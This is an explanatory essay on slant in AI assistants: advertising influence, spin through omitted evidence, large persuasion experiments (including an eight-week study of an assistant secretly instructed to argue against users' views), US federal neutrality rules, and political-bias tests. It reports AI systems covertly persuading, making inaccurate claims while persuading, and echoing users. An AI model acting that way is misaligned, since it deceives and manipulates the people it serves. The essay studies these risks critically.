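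Insufficient discounting does seem to carry over. In the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows a reduction of about 12 points, so labels may do some good, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026) similarly reports that in Cornell experiments with 2,500 people, telling participants that a writing assistant was biased did not change how far it shifted their views.

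Salvi and colleagues could not have observed the other effect found in the jar experiment, because they gave the chatbot the same instruction to persuade with and without labels. A language model presumably doesn't feel licensed by a disclosure, but the people who decide how hard it should sell might. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Users know that such an agent represents the advertiser, and the people who instruct it may treat that as permission to make it push.

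### What would let a user discount an interest

The formula for an assistant that echoes its user applies here too. Suppose an assistant recommends the owner's favoured product in 20% of cases whatever its merits, and is otherwise right 90% of the time, whichever product is better. The likelihood ratio of a recommendation for that product is then

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.92}{0.28} \approx 3.3$$

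instead of 9. A recommendation against the favoured product keeps the full 9. To use this, the user needs to know which product the owner favours and how often the interest decides the answer. A "Sponsored" label gives her the first and leaves her to guess the second, much like the people looking at the jar.

Keeping sales apart from answers is meant to reduce the 20% to zero, so that there is nothing to discount. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports an OpenAI executive's assurance that the ads are technically and visually separate from the answers. If the system picks the ad only after ChatGPT has finished writing, that ad cannot have affected that answer. The separation would also have to extend to training, where the people who decide what counts as a good answer should not be rewarded for the clicks that follow it.

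Users can't check any of this from a chat window, but outsiders can check part of it. ChatGPT's more expensive subscriptions have no ads, so researchers could ask the same shopping questions on accounts with and without ads and count how often each recommends an advertiser. They would have to make sure both used the same model, and they would miss a slant that affected both. They could catch some of those cases by comparing answers about a company before and after it starts to advertise. For the rest, an auditor would need to see the instructions, the training signals and the logs.

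Liability would protect even users who never read an audit. A single customer could hardly prove that a slight slant had changed her answer, so a claim would need evidence from thousands of answers. A regulator or a group of customers is better able to bring such a claim. OpenAI's promise helps because it is public and specific. If an audit found that companies rose in ChatGPT's recommendations after they bought ads, OpenAI would have to explain why.

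## Persuasion experiments: how true statements can mislead

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out most of what counts against its conclusion. A fact-checker looking for false sentences would find little wrong with such an answer, as would a researcher counting ChatGPT's recommendations to see whether it favours advertisers. Suppose the tenant's landlord writes to her that he has fitted new locks, repainted the hall and never raised her rent. All of this is true, but he doesn't mention that the deadline for returning her deposit has passed.

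*Spin* is an undisclosed choice of facts, wording or emphasis that a speaker makes to move a hearer towards a conclusion for a reason other than its truth. The landlord wants to keep the tenant's money, so he wants her to conclude that he has treated her fairly. Manson (2012), in *Making Sense of Spin*, similarly describes spin as making selective claims to promote something, and adds that the spinner's account differs from how he sees the matter himself. Manson separates choosing which aspects of a situation to mention from choosing the words, as when a landlord calls a rent increase an "adjustment". A speaker who only chooses which aspects to mention can remain truthful, which is harder to do with loaded words.

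Spinning differs from lying because a liar says what he believes to be false. It also differs from error. A friend who tells the tenant about four court rulings because she never found the other six may mislead her just as badly, but the friend has made a mistake. The landlord's lawyer may choose her facts as carefully as someone who is spinning, but if everyone in court knows whom she represents, she is arguing openly. She would be spinning if she gave the same speech while posing as a neutral adviser.

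An assistant may have no reasons of its own, but the people who write its instructions and decide what to reward in training do. Slant can also arise without anyone wanting it, as may have happened when ChatGPT's emphasis shifted towards its users' parties. That would not be spin under the definition above, but it could mislead a user just as much, because its effect depends on what the answer leaves out and what she assumes about the rest.

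### What silence tells a hearer

Grice (1975) argues in *Logic and Conversation* that those assumptions come from people expecting each other to cooperate in conversation. They expect a speaker to be truthful and relevant, to have evidence, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. Grice notes that a speaker who quietly breaks one of these expectations is liable to mislead. Suppose a motorist says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The motorist gathers that the garage is, or at least may be, open, since the reply would otherwise be irrelevant. If the passer-by knows that the garage closed last year, he has misled the motorist without saying anything false.

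Hearers also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In Grice's best-known example, a tutor writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy, because the tutor must know more and must realise that the reader wants that information. In another example, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". She concludes that the speaker doesn't know which town. Both speakers give less information than the hearer needs, but the hearers draw different kinds of conclusion because they have different beliefs about what the speaker knows.

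People who ask an assistant about the evidence on a question are in a worse position than either hearer. If the assistant mentions four studies, they will naturally assume that those are the only ones, or at least a fair sample. They have little idea what else it found.

### Four true sentences about ten studies

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether a herbal supplement improves sleep. Researchers have run ten independent studies on it. Each had a 0.6 probability of favouring the supplement if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Four favoured it and six did not. The assistant describes the four accurately and doesn't mention the other six.

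Each favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each unfavourable one has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The four that he hears about together have a ratio of

$$1.5^4 \approx 5.1$$

while all ten have a ratio of

$$1.5^4 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.44$$

If he began at 50%, the four studies raise his confidence to 84%, but the full record supports only 31%. He understood each study correctly, but he asked how likely four studies were to come out favourably when he should have asked how likely the assistant was to show him four favourable ones.

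He can correct this if he knows how the assistant chose which studies to cite. If he knows that ten studies exist and that the assistant cites every favourable one and no others, he can infer that the missing six were unfavourable, which brings his estimate that the supplement works to 31%. But some rules leave out information that he can't recover. Suppose the assistant cites four favourable studies whenever it can find at least four among the ten. It can do this about 95% of the time if the supplement works and 62% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.5. If he knows this rule, his estimate should rise only to 60%. That is the right estimate given what he has heard, but he still can't tell whether the full record contains four favourable studies or ten.

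Leaving studies out can also make a reader less confident than he should be. If all ten had been favourable, an assistant that cited only four would have left him at 84% when all ten supported 98%. Few readers want to read about every study, so a useful answer has to omit most of them. The assistant could avoid misleading him by choosing its examples without regard to their results. It could also say that four of the ten studies favoured the supplement, which would be shorter than describing the four.

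### When suspicion forces a speaker to reveal everything

Economists have studied whether suspicion alone can make a self-interested speaker disclose what he knows. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the main argument separately in 1981. They considered speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The customer should wonder about the charts the salesman did not show.

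Suppose that furnaces come in ten equally common grades, from 1 to 10, and that every seller has a certificate showing their furnace's grade. Buyers pay according to the grade they expect.

1. If no seller shows a certificate, buyers expect the average grade, 5.5. Sellers with grades 6 to 10 can then get more by showing theirs.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has a grade from 1 to 5, so they expect 3. Sellers with grades 4 and 5 show their certificates.
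3. The expected grade of a silent seller falls to 2, so the seller with grade 3 speaks up, and after that the seller with grade 2.
4. Only sellers with grade 1 stay silent, and every buyer knows what their silence means.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It works only because buyers know that every seller has a certificate. Similarly, a user who knew that ten studies existed could treat each missing one as unfavourable, so the assistant's owner would gain nothing by hiding any.

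Suppose the man asking about the supplement doesn't know how many studies the assistant found. He thinks it equally likely that it found only four, which may or may not all be favourable, or all ten. He knows that it cites every favourable study it finds. When it cites four, he should move to about 47%, since those may be all it found or just the favourable part of a mostly unfavourable record. An assistant that has hidden six unfavourable studies therefore leaves him 16 points above what the record supports. An honest assistant that found only four leaves him far below the 84% that its evidence deserves. His suspicion no longer forces assistants to disclose unfavourable studies, and it penalises honest sources for what dishonest ones do. The assistant may have nothing more to report, like the person who may simply not know the town and unlike Grice's tutor, who must know more.

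Even when hearers know that a speaker is holding something back, many aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where players with private information tended to disclose it only when it was favourable. Many of the players they were informing trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. A person who asks an assistant about a supplement seldom finds out what its answer left out, so there is little reason to expect him to learn to be more suspicious.

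Selecting which true statements to make can still help the hearer. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and shows that both speaker and hearer can benefit. For example, a voter who takes the bus to work may well prefer hearing about a candidate's transport plan to hearing about the candidate's record on fishing quotas. The benefit depends partly on how much competition the speaker faces and on whether hearers are wary.

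### Persuasion by the number of claims

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that chatbots change minds mainly by supplying facts, or what look like facts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

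The researchers also randomly assigned the models' strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to emphasise facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

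Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Of the 466,769 claims, 81% counted as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

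The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, since the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number. Telling one model to fabricate information also did not make it more persuasive, but that test is weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

These accuracy figures don't measure omission. The fact-checking procedure rated each claim separately, so the four sentences about the supplement would have scored 100%. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The experiment could not show how often that happened, because a question such as whether the government should raise a tax has no agreed, complete set of relevant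 facts to check the conversations against.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuading, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which positions they would argue for, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Listeners typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model.

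| Who argued | Shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. This doesn't prove that making fewer claims reduced the AI's advantage, because the limit also made its messages shorter and slower. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than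 the number of accurate claims did.

Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The number of claims is as poor a guide to whether an AI assistant is right as an expert tone is, because a language model can produce dozens for either side of most questions in a few seconds. Their content may still be good evidence, but a listener would have to check the claims and find out what they leave out, and has little chance to do so when hearing 37 of them in a quarter of an hour.

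The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a median of ten months later. Among those they could reach, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss an issue with a model that was obviously trying to convince them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what people fear from a company that wants to influence its users. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. 3,160 registered voters in three US states then spent four weeks getting used to it.

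For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other participants used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

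The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The covert arguments would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the vote could be zero.

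After five weeks, only a third of the covert assistant's users had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the assistant's users still never saw it mention the subject. Low exposure does not fully explain the assistant's small effect, which was an estimated 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did encounter the argument. This may be because a brief aside in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore. The covert assistant's remarks about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open assistant.

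Its users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary version did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for a very small gain.

This is good evidence against the fear that an assistant could shift a population's politics by slipping arguments into conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. It is weaker evidence about spin in answers to direct questions, because someone who asks about a supplement has already raised the subject, so the assistant doesn't have to bring it up.

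Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to his situation. Before the eight weeks began, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They instructed it to present a more positive view to some participants and a balanced one to others. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. They treat this as similar to the open conversations, since people had a set task on a set topic. But a spinning assistant would also give an answer with an undisclosed slant to someone who asked about the subject.

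Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. This small share limits how far a slanted assistant could move a whole electorate, but the assistant could still mislead a voter who does ask, or a patient who asks about her knee.

### Is it spin to persuade people with good evidence?

Persuasive chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence wasn't compelling enough or didn't address each person's own reasons. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo and gave the evidence that had convinced them,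 and the model responded to that evidence. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

Later tests have mostly supported this. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories. The dialogues reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, rather more than their own open conversation did. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the result to beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. So an AI can be both highly accurate and strongly persuasive, despite the trade-off in the political experiments.

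The researchers decided in advance which way the model should push, and it selected its facts accordingly. By the definition above, this was still not spin. The model argued openly, since people could see which side it was on when it rebutted their evidence, and the researchers wanted people to give up these theories because they thought the evidence was against them. Similarly, a doctor who explains to a worried parent why a vaccine is safe has a conclusion in mind and leaves out most of the literature. She is not spinning if she holds that conclusion because of the literature and would tell the parent about any study that ought to change it.

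Neither the fact-checker's 99.2% nor the size of the effect can establish this second point. The 99.2% covers what the model said, not what it left out. As for the size of the effect, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Costello and others in which language models also convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. If a technique can persuade people of either side, a listener persuaded by it has learned little about which side is right. He needs some reason to think that whoever chose the side chose it because of the evidence.

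To test for that, researchers could give an assistant ten invented studies of a supplement, four of them favourable, and ask whether the supplement works. They could then reverse every result and ask again. An assistant that follows the evidence should change its conclusion. One with hidden instructions to promote the supplement would recommend it both times, with four favourable studies to cite in the first test and six in the second.

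## The US federal rule on neutral AI, and the tests of neutrality

The US government has had a rule against some hidden instructions of this kind since 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319. The order restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of what Trump wants to prevent. One image model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but accepted the same request for other races. A third model said that a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump attributes such behaviour to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he describes as a destructive ideology.

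The order covers only what agencies buy, and Trump writes in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private marketplace. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the order could still affect the answers the public gets.

Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, a model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in its outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible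 to the end user".

### What "intentionally" and "readily accessible" allow

The ban on encoding judgements covers only what a developer does intentionally, so it is narrower than the word "neutrality" suggests. It does not apply to a model that leans left only because its training text did, or to Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions, if xAI was right that nobody had planned them.

A developer may deliberately slant a model if users can easily find out. Suppose a federal housing agency buys an assistant to answer tenants' questions, and the vendor uses the system prompt to make it argue against rent caps. If tenants can read that instruction through a link beside the answer, this part of the rule seems to permit the slant. If the instruction is secret, the vendor has broken the rule. The ban therefore comes close to a ban on spin, since a slant counts as spin only if it is deliberate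 and undisclosed.

The value of disclosure depends largely on who sees it. The order lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. But the guidance that followed has vendors give these documents to the agency, which doesn't help a tenant reading an answer. Publishing the prompt would help her more, though Grok's published prompts did not reveal everything that shaped its answers. Experiments with labelled advertising suggest that even a tenant who reads the instruction may not discount the answer enough.

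### From the order to the contracts

The guidance came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money. Its director's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of matters such as the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

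If an agency needs more information, for instance because the public will interact with the model, it can request the system prompt, the results of bias tests, and details of content filters and of any training done abroad. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the regulations of any other government. Where practicable, it should not demand the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The memorandum exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

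Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memorandum only requires vendors to provide information and does not prohibit any particular model. But under the memorandum, agencies should make the requirements material to payment, and they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, that vendor must then also pay the cost of removing the system.

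Each agency writes its own contracts, and their standards differ. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) sets a strict standard. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias and fix, at no extra charge, any systematic bias the government finds. If it fails to do so in time, the department can withhold payment, switch off parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or end the contract.

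The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, tightened its draft AI clause and then loosened it. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the two principles. The June draft required them to ensure compliance, not just make efforts to. The final clause, in force since 19 October, calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users want facts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" was removed. The government may still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it may suspend a model at any time.

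The final clause also caps the vendor's share of removal costs at 25% of an order's value if the government ends the order because of a violation. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation and seven days to report a change that materially increases a model's bias.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for telling vendors what to document and for writing the principles into contracts. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the military can adapt the language to the risks of what it is buying.

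### What contractors and critics object to

The administration justifies the rule by arguing that social agendas built into a model make it less accurate, and that taxpayers should not pay for such models. Contractors mostly object that they cannot deliver what the rule demands. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors who say they cannot in general "guarantee model neutrality", because many of them resell or operate models that other companies built. The software company Palantir considered it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does, and urged the GSA to withdraw the June draft.

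Critics worry more about what officials could do with the rule. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the rule's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Changes to the GSA's clause relieved some other critics. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, welcomed the changes and thinks they show how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the vendor.

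McSherry's worry is reasonable because the government can suspend a model at any time. A vendor unsure what counts as ideological has an incentive to guess what current officials would object to and train the model to avoid it. The assistant's answers would then depend on a large customer's interests, much as they might depend on an advertiser's. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for such pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

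### Neutral in procedure, in aim or in effect

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguishes several things that people might mean by a neutral state. His distinctions also fit AI assistants:

- An assistant is neutral in *procedure* if it arrives at its answers by rules that people can accept whatever their politics, such as reporting what the evidence supports.
- It is neutral in *aim* if nobody designed it to favour one outlook over another.
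- It is neutral in *effect* if no outlook gains or loses followers because of it.

An assistant can be neutral in one of these ways without being neutral in the others. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), discusses an example from Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. He knows the older child will win if he stays out. Staying out may be neutral in aim but not in effect. Rawls thought that no state could be neutral in effect, because even a just constitution makes some ways of life easier to pass on than others.

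The executive order mainly demands neutrality of aim, since it forbids developers to encode judgements *intentionally*. Its truth-seeking principle concerns procedure. Neither principle requires neutrality of effect, and truth-seeking will violate it whenever one party makes more false claims than another. The Energy Department's clause comes closer to requiring neutrality of effect, at least in the answers themselves, because it forbids answers that disadvantage any viewpoint. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, the true answer is no, which disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. A contractor that read the clause literally could not obey both principles, though the department would presumably read it more sensibly. The final GSA clause requires little more than a sound procedure.

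The evidence an agency needs depends on which kind of neutrality it wants. Instructions and training criteria can show what a developer aimed for. To judge procedure, an inspector has to see how the model selects and weighs its sources. To judge effects, an inspector has to count answers or survey their readers.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why no assistant can fully achieve it. The ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Taking the middle ground isn't neutral either, because moderates have a political position too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. A model also learns from text and ratings produced by people with opinions. Finally,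 because a model's output is partly random, it could be neutral on average but biased in a particular answer.

They add that nobody can establish whether an assistant is neutral, because its effects are too uncertain to judge and no one can fully know what a decision-maker intended.

These arguments are strong against neutrality of effect but less so against the other kinds. Moderates have a position too, so an assistant should not simply adopt the moderate view, but it doesn't follow that an assistant takes a position when it describes that view alongside the others. Tolerance is a value, but most people who disagree about rent caps can accept it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers defend a narrower kind of neutrality on this basis. A company also leaves better evidence of its intentions than most people do, because it has to write down what it wants from a model in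 prompts and grading instructions. An inspector who read those documents could find a line about rent caps, but could not rule out every hidden motive.

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that companies should give up. Raz wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single answer, three a whole system, and the last all the systems on the market. Here is what each could mean when someone asks whether cities should cap rents:

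| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains what a rent cap is | The facts it picks can still favour a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | The label may not stop the answer from influencing people |
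| Uniform neutrality | It gives landlords and tenants the same answer | It cannot adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It leans the way each user leans | It reinforces what people already believe |
| System transparency | Its maker publishes the system's known slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rival assistants lean in different directions | Users must know the slants and compare answers |

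An assistant cannot practise both uniform and reflective neutrality on the same question, so the eight forms of neutrality are not really degrees of the same thing. Reflective neutrality would count as neutral the personalised slant that Princeton researchers looked for in ChatGPT. That may be defensible when a user wants help expressing her own values, but an assistant that favours her view on a question of fact is only echoing her. The order's exception for "readily accessible" judgements amounts to transparency, which does not remove the slant.

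Reasonable pluralism can mislead people on questions of fact. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views as equals can make a poorly supported one look credible. An assistant that gave equal space to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism would look balanced but mislead the person who asked.

### How the companies test their own models

Vendors need test results to show agencies, and the two best-known tests came from vendors themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of *even-handedness*, which means giving opposing political requests the same depth, engagement and quality of help. The company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for similar things from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or an evaluation of the evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs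 for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing arguments and how often they refused to answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time.

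The comparison was not entirely fair to OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic used system prompts where they were public, and acknowledges that they can appreciably affect the results. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT was at the time. All five companies have since released newer models.

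OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes another approach. It uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five *axes*, or kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
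- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several views are legitimate
- refusing political questions without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant. OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias.

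That figure sounds more reassuring than it is, because most of those answers had nothing to do with politics. Suppose that 0.5% of them did, about the share of elections and voting in Claude's US conversations. If all the biased answers were political, the share of political answers showing bias could then be as high as

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.005} = 2\%$$

which is still low, but 200 times higher than 0.01%. OpenAI also excluded answers that relied on web search, and the chatbots that cited disguised campaign sites were getting them from the web.

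Neither test measures accuracy. An assistant could invent equally impressive statistics for both sides of a pair and do well on Anthropic's test. When the evidence favors one side, a model that honestly presented weaker evidence for the other might lose points, because the grader looks for similar strength of evidence.

### When a model grades itself

The obvious objection to both tests is that each company used its own model to grade the answers. That model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and its standard of fairness came from the same company that trained the models it was grading. OpenAI checked its grader against reference answers, but OpenAI had written those answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity.

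Anthropic replies that other graders gave similar results. On individual pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The two models' overall scores for the six systems had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The results are also more credible because Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and because its own models did not come first.

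The 92% is less impressive than it looks because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed a random 90% of pairs, they would agree on

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

of them by chance. An agreement of 92% is only a little more than halfway from there to perfect agreement. Their agreement also can't rule out a slant that both models learned from the same text.

In an appendix, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the two graders on 250 prompts and finds that they disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some, one answer was polite and neutral but avoided the request, for example by remarking that the issue was complex. In others, both answers were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive. Claude's standard seems better to me, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about complexity has received less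 help. But a company that chooses the grader also chooses between standards like these.

### Tests by outsiders

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-grading by asking people. In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had about 10,000 Americans rate answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw more of it than Democrats did, but Democrats tended to see it too, which makes it hard to dismiss the result as partisan perception. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant.

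In June 2026, The Washington Post ran its own test based on those questions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) puts the left-leaning share at 80%. Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports that the test also covered Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Arya. Even models marketed as conservative, such as Grok, used left-leaning arguments more often on average.

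The Post's measure counts an answer as balanced if it offers arguments from both sides. That makes sense for a question about values, such as how much a country should spend on defence. But a one-sided reply to a factual question with a well-established answer may be correct. The 80% therefore measures how often ChatGPT leaned left, and someone would have to check the questions one by one to find out how often it was wrong to do so.

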